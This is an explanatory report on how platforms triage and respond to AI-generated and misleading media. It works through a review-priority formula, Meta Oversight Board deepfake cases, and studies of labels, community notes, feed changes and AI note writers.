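One of her explanations for the gap also applies to review queues. A fake video of a head of state gets international coverage, while abuse in schools and fraud against families mostly appear as totals in annual reports. Moderators who judge harm by news coverage or view counts are likely to make the same mistake as the researchers.

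### Can reviewers judge harm consistently?

Critics of harm-based triage can argue that whether someone altered a video is a question of fact, whereas how much harm it will do is partly a matter of opinion. A moderator who thinks a party is dangerous may judge its posts more harmful than similar posts from its opponents. The Oversight Board noted that judging how someone made an item carries less risk of bias against particular viewpoints. On the Biden post, a majority of the Board's members thought the looping was too obvious to mislead most viewers, but a minority thought it could. They also disagreed about whether the caption was a permissible accusation or a malicious attack.

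Fact-checkers disagree about harm too. In interviews by Sehat and colleagues, those from regions with a lot of false health information were particularly concerned about topics on which the public lacked information. Those from places where religious or political conflict was the main problem thought this lack of information was unimportant. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the same rumour can be harmless in one country and deadly in another, but the disagreement makes a single global standard hard to apply.

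One reply is that judgments about fakery are not very consistent either. The Board did not think it technically feasible to distinguish AI-generated content from other content at scale, and the detectors tested on X images were right only 58% to 70% of the time. Another reply is that a rule can be easy to apply and still produce bad results. Meta and the Board agreed that the Biden clip did not break the old policy, which Oversight Board co-chair Michael McConnell said "makes little sense". These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because better evidence can settle whether someone altered a video but not whether a ruined reputation is worse than 200 lost votes.

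Reviewers can reduce the problem by separating facts from values. There are definite answers to questions such as what time the polls close, whether a polling station is open, and whether a post includes someone's home address. Sehat and colleagues argue that claims are easier to compare within one category of harm than across categories. Except in cases of imminent physical danger, they recommend that organisations decide in advance how to weigh different categories instead of leaving this to individual reviewers.

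The vaccine study offers some evidence that such judgments can be accurate. Ratings of the headlines predicted fairly well which ones would discourage vaccination. But the ratings covered one topic and averaged many people's opinions, so one moderator with a minute per post would probably do worse. Sehat and colleagues also did not measure how often two people using FABLE give the same answers. A platform could find out by having two reviewers independently score the same few hundred posts. Until someone does, harm scores are a better basis for deciding what to review first than for deciding what to remove.

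## Ranking the queue: a worked example and two failures at Meta

A reviewer who has estimated how much harm a post does per view still has to decide whether to look at it before the other posts in the queue. That depends on how many more people will see the post, how much of the harm an intervention could stop, and how long the review will take. A simple score combines these:

priority = (further views × harm per view × share averted) / review time

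The score is the harm a platform can expect to prevent per minute of a reviewer's time.

### What goes into the score

Further views are the views a post will get from now on if nobody intervenes. Past views matter only for predicting future ones. Forecasts made after half an hour are often wrong by a factor of two or three.

Harm per view is an average over everyone who sees the post, including people who laugh at it or scroll past. The unit is arbitrary, because only the ratio between two posts affects their order. This is the least certain of the four numbers, and two careful reviewers could easily differ by a factor of ten. Using a single average also assumes that every view does equal harm. That is reasonable for a false polling date, but a faked video of a teacher may do most of its damage in the first few hundred views in the teacher's own town.

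The share averted is the product of the chance that the review will justify an action, the share of further views still to come when the action takes effect, and the share of the remaining harm that the action stops. Suppose 59% of a post's further views are still to come when the review ends. Demotion that blocks 60% of those views would avert about 35% of the harm. If there is a 50% chance that the review will justify demotion, the expected share averted is about 18%.

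Evidence about authenticity belongs in this factor. A true breaking story may go on to get ten million views, but the platform would take no action after reviewing it, so its score should be close to zero. In practice nobody knows at the start that the story is true, so it will often take up a reviewer's time anyway.

The score includes review time because a reviewer who is checking one post can't check others. In half an hour, a reviewer could check either one post with 600,000 units of preventable harm or three posts that take ten minutes each to review and have 300,000 units apiece. The three posts are the better choice because they total 900,000 units. Review times vary widely. A call to an election office may settle a claim about polling hours in five minutes, while forensic work on a noisy recording can take days.

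### Four posts in three orders

The queue and harm weights below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the share averted and the review time are the same for every post, so the score is further views times harm per view.

| Post | Further views | Harm per view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AI animal clip | 2,000,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| AI clip saying a candidate has quit | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
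| Genuine footage miscaptioned as ballot fraud | 400,000 | 2 | 800,000 |
| Deepfake of a local politician | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 |

A platform that puts authenticity first would pick out the three AI items. If it then ranked them from largest to smallest audience, it would review them in the order shown in the second column below.

| Place | Authenticity first | Audience first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
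| 1 | Animal clip | Animal clip | Ballot footage |
| 2 | Candidate has quit | Ballot footage | Candidate has quit |
| 3 | Local politician | Candidate has quit | Local politician |
| 4 | Ballot footage is never flagged | Local politician | Animal clip |

If reviewers have time for two items, ranking by authenticity covers 36% of the total harm in the queue, ranking by audience covers 57%, and ranking by the score covers 93%. The comparison is circular, though, because the score and the harm totals use the same weights, so if the weights are wrong, the 93% is wrong too.

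Small errors can change which item comes first. If the reviewer had given the clip about the candidate a weight of 10 instead of 5, it would have scored 1,000,000 and come first. Any weight above 8 would have put it first.

Suppose that the view forecast and the harm weight are each typically off by a factor of three, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then the ballot footage should rank above the clip about the candidate only about 58% of the time, which is little better than chance, while the animal clip should rank above the ballot footage well under 1% of the time. A score this rough can keep harmless viral posts away from reviewers, but it can't settle the order of two serious ones. That hardly matters when both will be reviewed within minutes. When there is time to review only one, a second opinion on the harm weights helps more than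 a more precise forecast of views.

The last two factors can also reverse the order. If checking the ballot footage means calling several polling stations and takes twice as long as calling the candidate's campaign, the footage's score halves to 400,000 and it drops to second place.

### Reserving capacity for severe harm

With two review slots, nobody reviews the deepfake of the local politician. Doubling its harm weight would raise its score to only 200,000. It would need a weight above 100, or more than 25,000 further views, to overtake the clip about the candidate. It won't be reviewed later either, because new posts keep arriving and its score falls as its remaining views shrink.

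A much larger weight for posts that attack one person, such as 200, would put the deepfake first. But no single weight per view works for all such posts, because the harm to a victim doesn't grow in proportion to the audience. With a weight of 200, a similar fake in a group of 50 people would score only 10,000, while a crude and obvious fake of a film star with a million views to come would score 200 million and go ahead of everything else.

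Reviewers who have underestimated the harm of fakes with small audiences also never open one, so the error persists, whereas they do see viral posts and may correct the weights if they have underestimated the harm of those.

A platform can deal with both problems by setting aside some reviewers for severe harm and admitting posts to their queue on grounds other than views, such as a report from the person depicted. How much preventable harm the platform gives up by doing this depends on how many review slots it has. In the example, giving the second slot to the local politician means giving up 500,000 units of preventable harm to get 100,000. But suppose a platform can review 100 posts an hour, and the second post scores half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Setting aside five slots then means dropping posts 96 to 100, which account for about 1% of the harm in the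 top 100. Setting aside 20 means giving up about 4%.

The reserve has to match the number of reports. If 30 people an hour report fakes of themselves and each report takes six minutes, the platform needs three reviewers who do nothing else. With two, the backlog would grow by ten reports an hour. When few reports come in, the spare reviewers can return to the main queue.

Some people would abuse such a queue. A politician could report a genuine recording as a fake to get it removed. But a place in the queue only guarantees that a person will look at the post, so a false report takes up a few minutes of the platform's time and doesn't harm the recording's author.

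A harder objection is that the reserve favours an identifiable victim over many unnamed voters, even though the voters lose more by the score. Whether a platform owes such a victim a review is a value judgment. The arithmetic shows only how much the reserve takes from the rest of the queue, which is little for a large platform and a lot for an election office with two staff.

### Haifa: a viral fake in a full queue

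On June 15, 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted the video of a ruined Haifa mentioned earlier. The video is 23 seconds long, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The facts below come from the Oversight Board's full decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 10, 2026).

The page had 161,000 followers and presented itself as a news source, although the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. Text over the video read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", and the caption combined headlines about the war, wildfires and other unrelated subjects. The video closely resembled a TikTok video that the news agency AFP had identified as AI-generated. The page's video drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that it was fake.

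Six users reported the post nine times in all, but Meta's automated systems did not rank it high enough for human review. On the day it appeared, a classifier (software that sorts posts) also put it in the queue for Meta's outside fact-checkers. None of them rated it, which was not unusual given their backlog.

Meta has three labels for media that someone has made or altered digitally, and most of the routes to them depend on a person.

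| Label | What it is for | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Media made with AI | Automatically for still images with the right metadata; for video and audio, the user must disclose it or policy staff must step in |
| High Risk | Altered media that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter | In-house policy staff decide after someone escalates the post |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | In-house policy staff decide after someone escalates the post |

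The labels do not make Meta demote a post or stop recommending it. Someone who tries to reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up, which may discourage some people from sharing it. Nobody escalated the Haifa video until the Board chose the case, and by then Meta's policy staff thought too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

Meta had also activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of measures for emergencies, which had covered Israel since the attacks of October 7, 2023, and was extended to Iran when the war began. This did not change the automated moderation systems, and Meta handled the video with its existing models and thresholds. Meta also declared the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods, and the fact-checkers had published several fact-checks by the time of the ceasefire. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

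Meta defended leaving the video up by arguing that it was unlikely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm, and noted that no independent expert, such as a local partner, had flagged the video or the trend behind it. The Oversight Board agreed that the video should stay up. Missiles really were falling on Haifa, and the Board thought that exaggerating the damage had probably added to people's distress but was unlikely to make Israeli civilians violent or to influence the government's response. But it objected that Meta had not analysed the harm at all and had relied on the lack of warnings from its partners, many of whom had told the Board that Meta had become less responsive to them.

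The Board ruled that the video needed a High Risk AI label, and some members also wanted it demoted, which they considered proportionate in wartime. They thought Meta focused on imminent violence and missed slower damage, such as depriving people of the reliable information they need to hold governments to account. Under its existing rules, Meta would have demoted the video if a fact-checker had reviewed it and rated it "false."

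The same bottleneck arose in an earlier case, in March 2025, when a Facebook user reshared a manipulated protest video after the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta temporarily demoted the video and sent it to fact-checkers, but according to the Oversight Board, they had too many posts in their queue to get to it. The Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* found that the video was nearly identical to others that fact-checkers had already rated, and that it should have had priority.

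### The Scottish councillor: a small audience and a named victim

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an album about a Labour councillor in Scotland who had supported housing for asylum seekers. One video, apparently AI-generated, showed her saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The album also included a seemingly genuine photograph that named her and several other women at a protest against the far right, and a second video of a protester with apparently AI-generated audio. The caption accused her, without evidence, of tax evasion. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (September 17, 2026) reports that the album received just over 5,000 views and more than ten shares.

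The councillor and one other person reported the video. Meta's systems did not prioritise it, and no human looked at it. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. The other person then appealed to the Board. The councillor told the Board that she had tried several times to get the video removed and had also gone to the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026).

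When Meta's specialists finally examined the post, they decided to leave it up without a label. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) sets out their reasons:

- Private adults can report manipulated images of themselves and have Meta remove them, but adult public figures can't.
- The line about rape concerned the actions of some refugees, so it was not hate speech against refugees in general.
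- No trusted partner had flagged the video as false and likely to contribute to imminent harm, and it did not interfere with an election.
- It did not need a High Risk label because it was satirical, got little engagement and appeared outside an election or crisis.

Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the video seemed intended to be funny.

A majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that removing political speech should require stronger grounds. The Board agreed with Meta that the video did not break the bullying rules, which protect elected officials less than private people.

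The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority would have kept it up with a High Risk AI label, and called Meta's arguments about timing and reach "unconvincing". One minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred the milder AI Info label, since the video was a familiar kind of political satire. Another minority would have removed it as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta seldom applies its labels.

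Meta's strongest argument is satire. Exaggerating a politician's views into a monstrous fake quotation is an old form of mockery, and some viewers will have recognised it. But the Board found the portrayal realistic, and only a slight mismatch between the sound and the councillor's face gave it away. In a separate case about an AI-generated video of a Hungarian politician, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) argued that videos should be labelled whenever they pose a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, even if they are meant as satire or posted far from an election.

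### What a spread score would have changed

Ranking by spread would probably have moved the Haifa video up the queue, but how far is less certain. The Board cites a BBC report that three AI-generated videos about the same war drew more than 100 million views between them. If those views were evenly divided, each video had nearly 50 times as many as the Haifa post. In a queue with many videos like those, a post with 700,000 views might not have been reviewed. The 700,000 is also a final count, and nobody has published how quickly the views accumulated.

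The short review time is a better reason to put the video near the top. AFP had already examined a very similar video, so a reviewer who knew this would have needed only a minute to compare the two. If a full check takes half an hour, the match raises the post's score by a factor of 30. Meta extends a fact-checker's rating to copies only if they are identical or nearly identical, and the Board suspected that the added text had kept the Haifa video from qualifying. Weeks later, the Board found several other versions on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

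The score would also have depended on which queue the video was in. Meta's staff could have added the High Risk AI label, which might have made viewers more sceptical but would have left the video in recommendations. Fact-checkers could have rated it false, which would have reduced its distribution. If both reviews took the same time, the video should rank higher in the fact-checkers' queue than in Meta's, because their verdict would have prevented more of the harm.

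Lowering the automated thresholds under the Crisis Policy Protocol without adding reviewers would have sent more posts to a queue that was already too long. Giving posts about the war a higher harm weight would have reordered the queue without lengthening it. The Board instead asked Meta to assign staff during crises to look for dangerous posts, rather than wait for its partners to report them.

Ranking by spread would have pushed the councillor's video even further down the queue, because it resembles the deepfake in the worked example and had about the same audience. Meta also counted the small audience twice, since the specialists who eventually saw the post gave low engagement as a reason to withhold the label. Low reach may be a fair reason to review other posts first, but it is a poor reason to leave a post unlabelled after someone has reviewed it, when adding the label takes almost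 no effort.

Delay had a similar effect in the Haifa case, where Meta decided not to label the video because it had been slow to act. In both cases, Meta's staff examined the post and then defended the original outcome, so better ranking would have brought forward a decision that the Board considered wrong. A reserved queue for people who report fakes of themselves would have got the councillor a human reviewer, but under Meta's reading of its rules, the reviewer would probably have taken no action on the video.

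Some attacks on individuals do reach large audiences. On the same day, the Board ruled on an AI-generated video that mocked a young Muslim woman in Europe who had campaigned for better education about menstrual health. Bot Mutiny reports that manipulated videos and pictures of her had tens of millions of views across the internet. Ranking by spread might have caught some of those, especially if Meta had added up the views of related posts.

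### Checking the accounts behind a post

The Board noticed obvious signs of deception around the Haifa video and asked Meta who ran the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because it belonged to the same person or entity as a disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. This removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible for Stars, which lets viewers pay creators. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026) identifies two purposes of wartime fakes, earning income for creators and serving the warring sides' psychological operations.

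Meta did not have to prove that the video was synthetic or decide how much harm it did when it checked the accounts, because the administrators had broken other rules. Disabling those accounts also stopped everything else the page would have published. Even if checking an account takes three times as long as checking a post, it prevents more harm per minute when the account would otherwise publish more than two further posts as harmful as the first.

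But Meta made the check more than five months after the video appeared, so the check can have prevented very few of the 700,000 views. Account checks are also less useful against a real person who posts one malicious video under their own name. Meta did not penalise the user behind the councillor video for concealing the use of AI. It had told the Board in the Haifa case that it imposes such penalties only after repeated failures, and only when someone escalates the matter.

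Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations in the two September rulings and gave Meta 60 days to respond. One was to demote posts with a "high risk" label, which only some members had wanted in the Haifa decision. After that decision, WITNESS warned that Meta's record gave little reason to expect it to follow through, citing the company's response to 2024 recommendations on AI-generated sexual images.

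The Board also wants Meta to give priority to AI content that users report (Bell 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). This partly returns to ranking by authenticity, though the harmless animal clip would not get priority unless someone reported it. The change might have helped in both cases if Meta had known that the videos were synthetic. But at the time of the Haifa decision, Meta's automatic labelling worked only on still images, and the user who took that case to the Board had complained about "terrorism acts" without clearly knowing that the video was fake. Reported real footage with a false caption, such as the ballot footage that scored highest in the worked example, would also rank behind every reported AI clip.

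## Which interventions reduce spread, and by how much

Moving a post to the front of the review queue prevents harm only if the platform can then act on the post effectively. Studies of real platforms mostly find smaller effects than simulations predict, partly because the platforms acted after much of the audience had already seen the posts.

### How much proof each action needs

A platform needs no evidence about a post to ask every user to think about accuracy before sharing, or to add other friction, meaning a step or limit that slows sharing. Pausing recommendation, which means temporarily not suggesting a post to people who don't follow its author, requires evidence that the post is spreading fast and could plausibly do harm. Demotion also shows the post to fewer of the author's followers and usually lasts longer, so the platform should have some reason to suspect the post.

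Labels and notes are public statements, so they have to be true. An "AI-generated" label requires a finding that someone made the item with AI. A community note requires evidence that the post is misleading, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. Removal requires a finding that the post breaks a rule. Suspending an account usually requires evidence of repeated violations or a false identity, but not proof that any particular video is synthetic.

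A simple calculation shows why the milder actions can come before an authenticity check. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, B the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting before the check is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that pausing a harmful post for an hour prevents 90 units of harm, and pausing a legitimate post causes 10 units. The platform should then pause any post with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If deleting a legitimate post caused 270 units of harm and deleting a harmful one prevented only the same 90, the platform should delete only posts with more than a 75% chance of being harmful. Deletion would prevent more harm than a pause, but even if it prevented twice as much, the threshold would be 60%.

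Reversible actions have a low C because the platform can lift them when a check clears the post, but they still do some harm. If a platform limits a true report of a fire during its first hour, the report may never regain the audience it lost. And if nobody does the check, a temporary pause becomes a lasting restriction on a post that no one has found fault with.

### Prompts before sharing

Accuracy prompts, short messages reminding users to consider whether something is true, reduced resharing of misinformation by about 6% in field experiments on Facebook and Twitter. Researchers tested a variety of messages, and the wording made little difference. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which reviews research on platform design, considers the evidence for these prompts convincing. The experiments delivered the prompts as ads, so a prompt at the moment of sharing could do better or worse.

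If each person shares 6% less, the total number of posts could fall by more than 6%. In simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 10% less sharing led to 26.4% fewer posts, but only if large accounts also shared less, and those accounts may ignore a prompt.

Other gentle messages have not reduced spread. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports a test of a video that teaches people to recognise manipulative tactics. In September 2021, the Twitter users in the group that received the video posted more than eight million tweets with links, and 0.47% of these linked to unreliable sites, the same share as in the control group.

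Twitter tried stronger friction in 2020 by making users add a comment before they shared news articles. Forwarding limits on messaging apps are another form of friction.

### Changing what appears in the feed

The evidence for pausing the recommendation of a single post comes mostly from simulations like those described earlier. But Meta changed its feeds on a large scale around the 2020 US election, and researchers have measured some of the results.

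Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used Facebook's data on views of news links and an outside service's ratings of news sites. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

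This is observational evidence, with no control group. The public doesn't know when Meta introduced most of the changes or what each did, so nobody outside the company can say which ones worked. False claims about the election were probably more common than usual in those months. If so, the true effect of the changes may be larger than 24%. Meta has since withdrawn them, and some employees have said it did so to help the company grow.

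Turning off ranking may increase the spread of untrustworthy content. In a randomised experiment that Bagchi and colleagues discuss, some Facebook users got a chronological feed from September to December 2020. The ordinary ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some of that gap may be due to the emergency changes, which improved the ranked feed partway through the experiment.

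Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, tested a drastic form of friction by removing all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting US Facebook users for three months around the same election. Those users saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news at the end. Suppressing sharing in general therefore keeps true reports from people as well as hoaxes, which is a reason to slow particular posts instead.

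One field experiment comes close to testing demotion after fact-checks. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) studied pages, groups, accounts and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation. For three months around the 2020 election, Meta kept their posts out of the feeds of half of the almost 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70%.

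A source counted as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. The measure could then apply to its new posts immediately, without anyone checking each one. But it also hid those sources' true posts, and it could not affect accounts with no fact-checking record.

Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. The most exposed 2.5% of users got about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups from such sources. A platform could therefore prevent most of the exposure by changing the feeds of fewer than a quarter of its users.

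Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure they tested is no longer possible there and that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably.

### Less exposure, same beliefs

The 70% fall in exposure had no measurable effect on any of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, ability to tell true from false, polarisation and trust in the media. The reshare experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions either. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, three of the 2020 experiments changed what people saw without notably changing their attitudes or behaviour off the platforms.

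These results seriously challenge the practice of counting prevented views as prevented harm. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney gives several reasons to interpret them cautiously. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and the emergency changes had already made the control group's feeds cleaner than usual. Participants were volunteers, and sources counted as trustworthy if fact-checkers had not caught them. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

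The experiment measured general attitudes that people form over years, whereas a false report that a polling station has closed needs to mislead a voter only once. Effects on voting are even harder to detect, because with about 8,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 1.5-percentage-point gap in turnout, and many local elections are closer than that. The 2020 experiments therefore give good evidence that three months with fewer posts from known offenders did not change people's politics, but little evidence about the effect of stopping one hoax the day before a vote.

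### What AI labels do

Labels are meant to change what people believe about a post they have already seen. In two experiments in October and December 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*) showed each of 7,579 Americans a post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 SD is usually considered small.

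In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label that called the image AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

The plain "AI-generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the labels "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce it. A platform that wants a label to slow a post's spread should therefore say what is wrong with the post, which takes more evidence than saying that a model made the picture.

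Labels on platforms may have less effect than those in the experiments, where participants saw one post by itself and some still overlooked the label. The experiments are also three years old, and people are now more familiar with AI-generated images.

Several later studies found that labels have side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labeled AI images and 82.1% of those with unlabeled ones. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated ones.

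Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity score, on which guessing gives zero, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. That is a bad rule on X, where most of the misleading images that users flagged were genuine pictures with false captions.

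In Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 877 German Instagram users each saw six authentic and six AI-generated or AI-altered images in April 2025. In the labelled groups, three of the six AI images had a label. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 SD and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.06 SD.

The increase for each unlabelled image is about a fifth the size of the effect on each labelled one, but a real feed has far more than five unlabelled images for each labelled one, so the increase could be larger in total. Whether the total effect is good depends on which images gain. The increase was clearer for authentic photographs than for unlabelled AI images, which would be a benefit, but the study was too small to confirm the difference.

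*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar results from 11,044 people. Labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true, and labelling only some AI images made the rest look more authentic. Wittenberg and colleagues found a different result for sharing. In *It Works When It Works*, people learned from labels how political images were made, but the labels changed neither their judgment of the truth nor their intention to engage. So the effect of an AI label on belief varies between studies, and its effect on sharing is small or uncertain.

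Labeling a message as AI-generated can also leave it just as persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about public policy. The argument was about equally persuasive whether it was attributed to an AI, to a human expert, or to no one. The experiment used text, and labels may affect fake recordings differently.

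### What community notes do

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X for which users had proposed notes between 16 March and 23 June 2023. They recorded each post's views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes for three weeks. X displayed a note on 6,757 of the posts because raters found it helpful, and the other 33,321 never had a visible note.

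The study estimated what would have happened without a note by building a synthetic control for each noted post, which is a weighted average of posts without notes. The weights are chosen so that the average's views, likes, replies and reposts closely match those of the noted post before the note appeared. Suppose a post has 400 reposts when it gets a note, and a blend of 30% of one post and 70% of another has followed almost the same path. If the blend reaches 600 reposts two days later and the noted post reaches 500, the note prevented an estimated 100 reposts.

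As a check, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the controls were good.

The table shows the average effects 48 hours after a note appeared.

| Measure | Fall after the note | Lifetime reduction | Share still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
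| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

The last column is the lifetime reduction divided by the fall after the note. For reposts, 11.6 / 46.1 is about a quarter, so about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

The average noted post would have had 2.89 million views without its note, and had 2.73 million with it. Notes probably reduce views much less than they reduce reposts because many views don't depend on reposts. Repost chains also became shorter after a note, which suggests that notes influence people further from the author more than they influence the author's own followers.

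Timing explains much of the difference between posts. Slaughter and colleagues divided them into four equal groups by how soon the note appeared.

| Note appeared after | Fall in reposts after the note | Lifetime reduction in reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

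For the first two days, a late note still discourages many of the people who see it, but fewer people are left to see it. These are associations and may not be causal, since posts that get notes quickly may differ in other ways. They are consistent with the expectation that a later note misses more of a post's views. Posts with notes also circulate much longer than the median tweet.

Very late notes may draw attention to a post. In the slowest group, views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected and replies 27% higher, though likes and reposts fell. Posts with few reposts sometimes gained attention too. This seems to support fact-checkers who leave obscure claims alone to avoid publicising them, at least on X.

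Notes seem to work well on synthetic media when they appear in time. Their effects on reposts were among the largest when the note writer was concerned about altered media or misleading satire. Notes cut later reposts by 46% to 51% on posts with images or video, compared with 38% on posts with only text.

Other research mostly supports these figures. Chuai and colleagues (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds that authors deleted them by 103%. Their estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues covered were between 46% and 55%.

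An earlier study of the gradual roll-out of notes on X found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts overall, probably because notes came too late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes that result as a limited aggregate reduction. It is compatible with the 11.6% reduction in reposts, which applies only to posts that displayed a note. In the 2023 data, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. If those posts had drawn about as many reposts as the others, the reduction across all posts with a proposed note would be only about 2%, which a study of the whole programme could easily miss.

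### Faster notes

Since 2023, X has made the system calculate ratings faster and automatically attach an existing note to other posts with the same image or link, so one note can cover many copies of a fake. Even so, Laprevotte reports that notes appear 26 hours after a post on average, and that X publishes only 9% of proposed notes. Meta, which began using a similar system in 2025, publishes 6%. Meta concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend its pilot to more countries.

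Much of the wait comes from X's scoring algorithm, which starts each note with a low score and needs a number of helpful ratings to raise it, so a well-liked note with few ratings stays hidden. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data covering 857,256 notes, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not, and independent raters judged these about as good as the notes that only X had published. The extra notes would probably matter more than the earlier publication, because an hour is a small gain on a 26-hour wait.

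AI may save more time. In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes, which human raters still have to approve. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at X, report that the number of notes displayed each day was 86% higher a year later. In June 2026, X's own AI writer supplied 52% of the displayed notes. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note, it proposed first 60% of the time.

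The AI writer can't start until X offers it a post, which happens after users ask for a note or do something similar, such as asking X's chatbot whether the post is true. In the largest and fastest of X's four feeds for AI writers, the median post was already 185 minutes old, and a tenth were no more than nine minutes old. In the smallest feed, which has the most requested posts, the median was about ten hours. Once written, a note needs roughly ten ratings before it can appear. Responding to user requests is a kind of triage by spread, since posts that few people see seldom attract requests.

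In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which politically moderate raters scored about ten percentage points higher than human notes. But on posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because there is seldom an authoritative source on whether a picture is fake.

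Earlier notes could double the lifetime reduction in reposts, from about 12% to 25%, if they moved posts from the second group in the table above to the first and if speed itself explains the difference between the groups. But X's figures count notes and their views, and don't measure how much less people shared the posts.

### Removing posts and accounts

If X had removed the posts in the 2023 data when their notes appeared, it would have prevented at most 41% of their lifetime views. Demotion that blocked 60% of those remaining views would have prevented about 24%, and the notes prevented 5.5%. Removal also does more damage when the platform is wrong, because a post restored on X a day later, after an appeal, has almost no audience left.

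Suspending an account prevents its future posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that some accounts with hundreds of thousands or millions of followers repeatedly spread misleading stories during the 2020 US election, but that Twitter rarely removed such accounts before the vote. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol.

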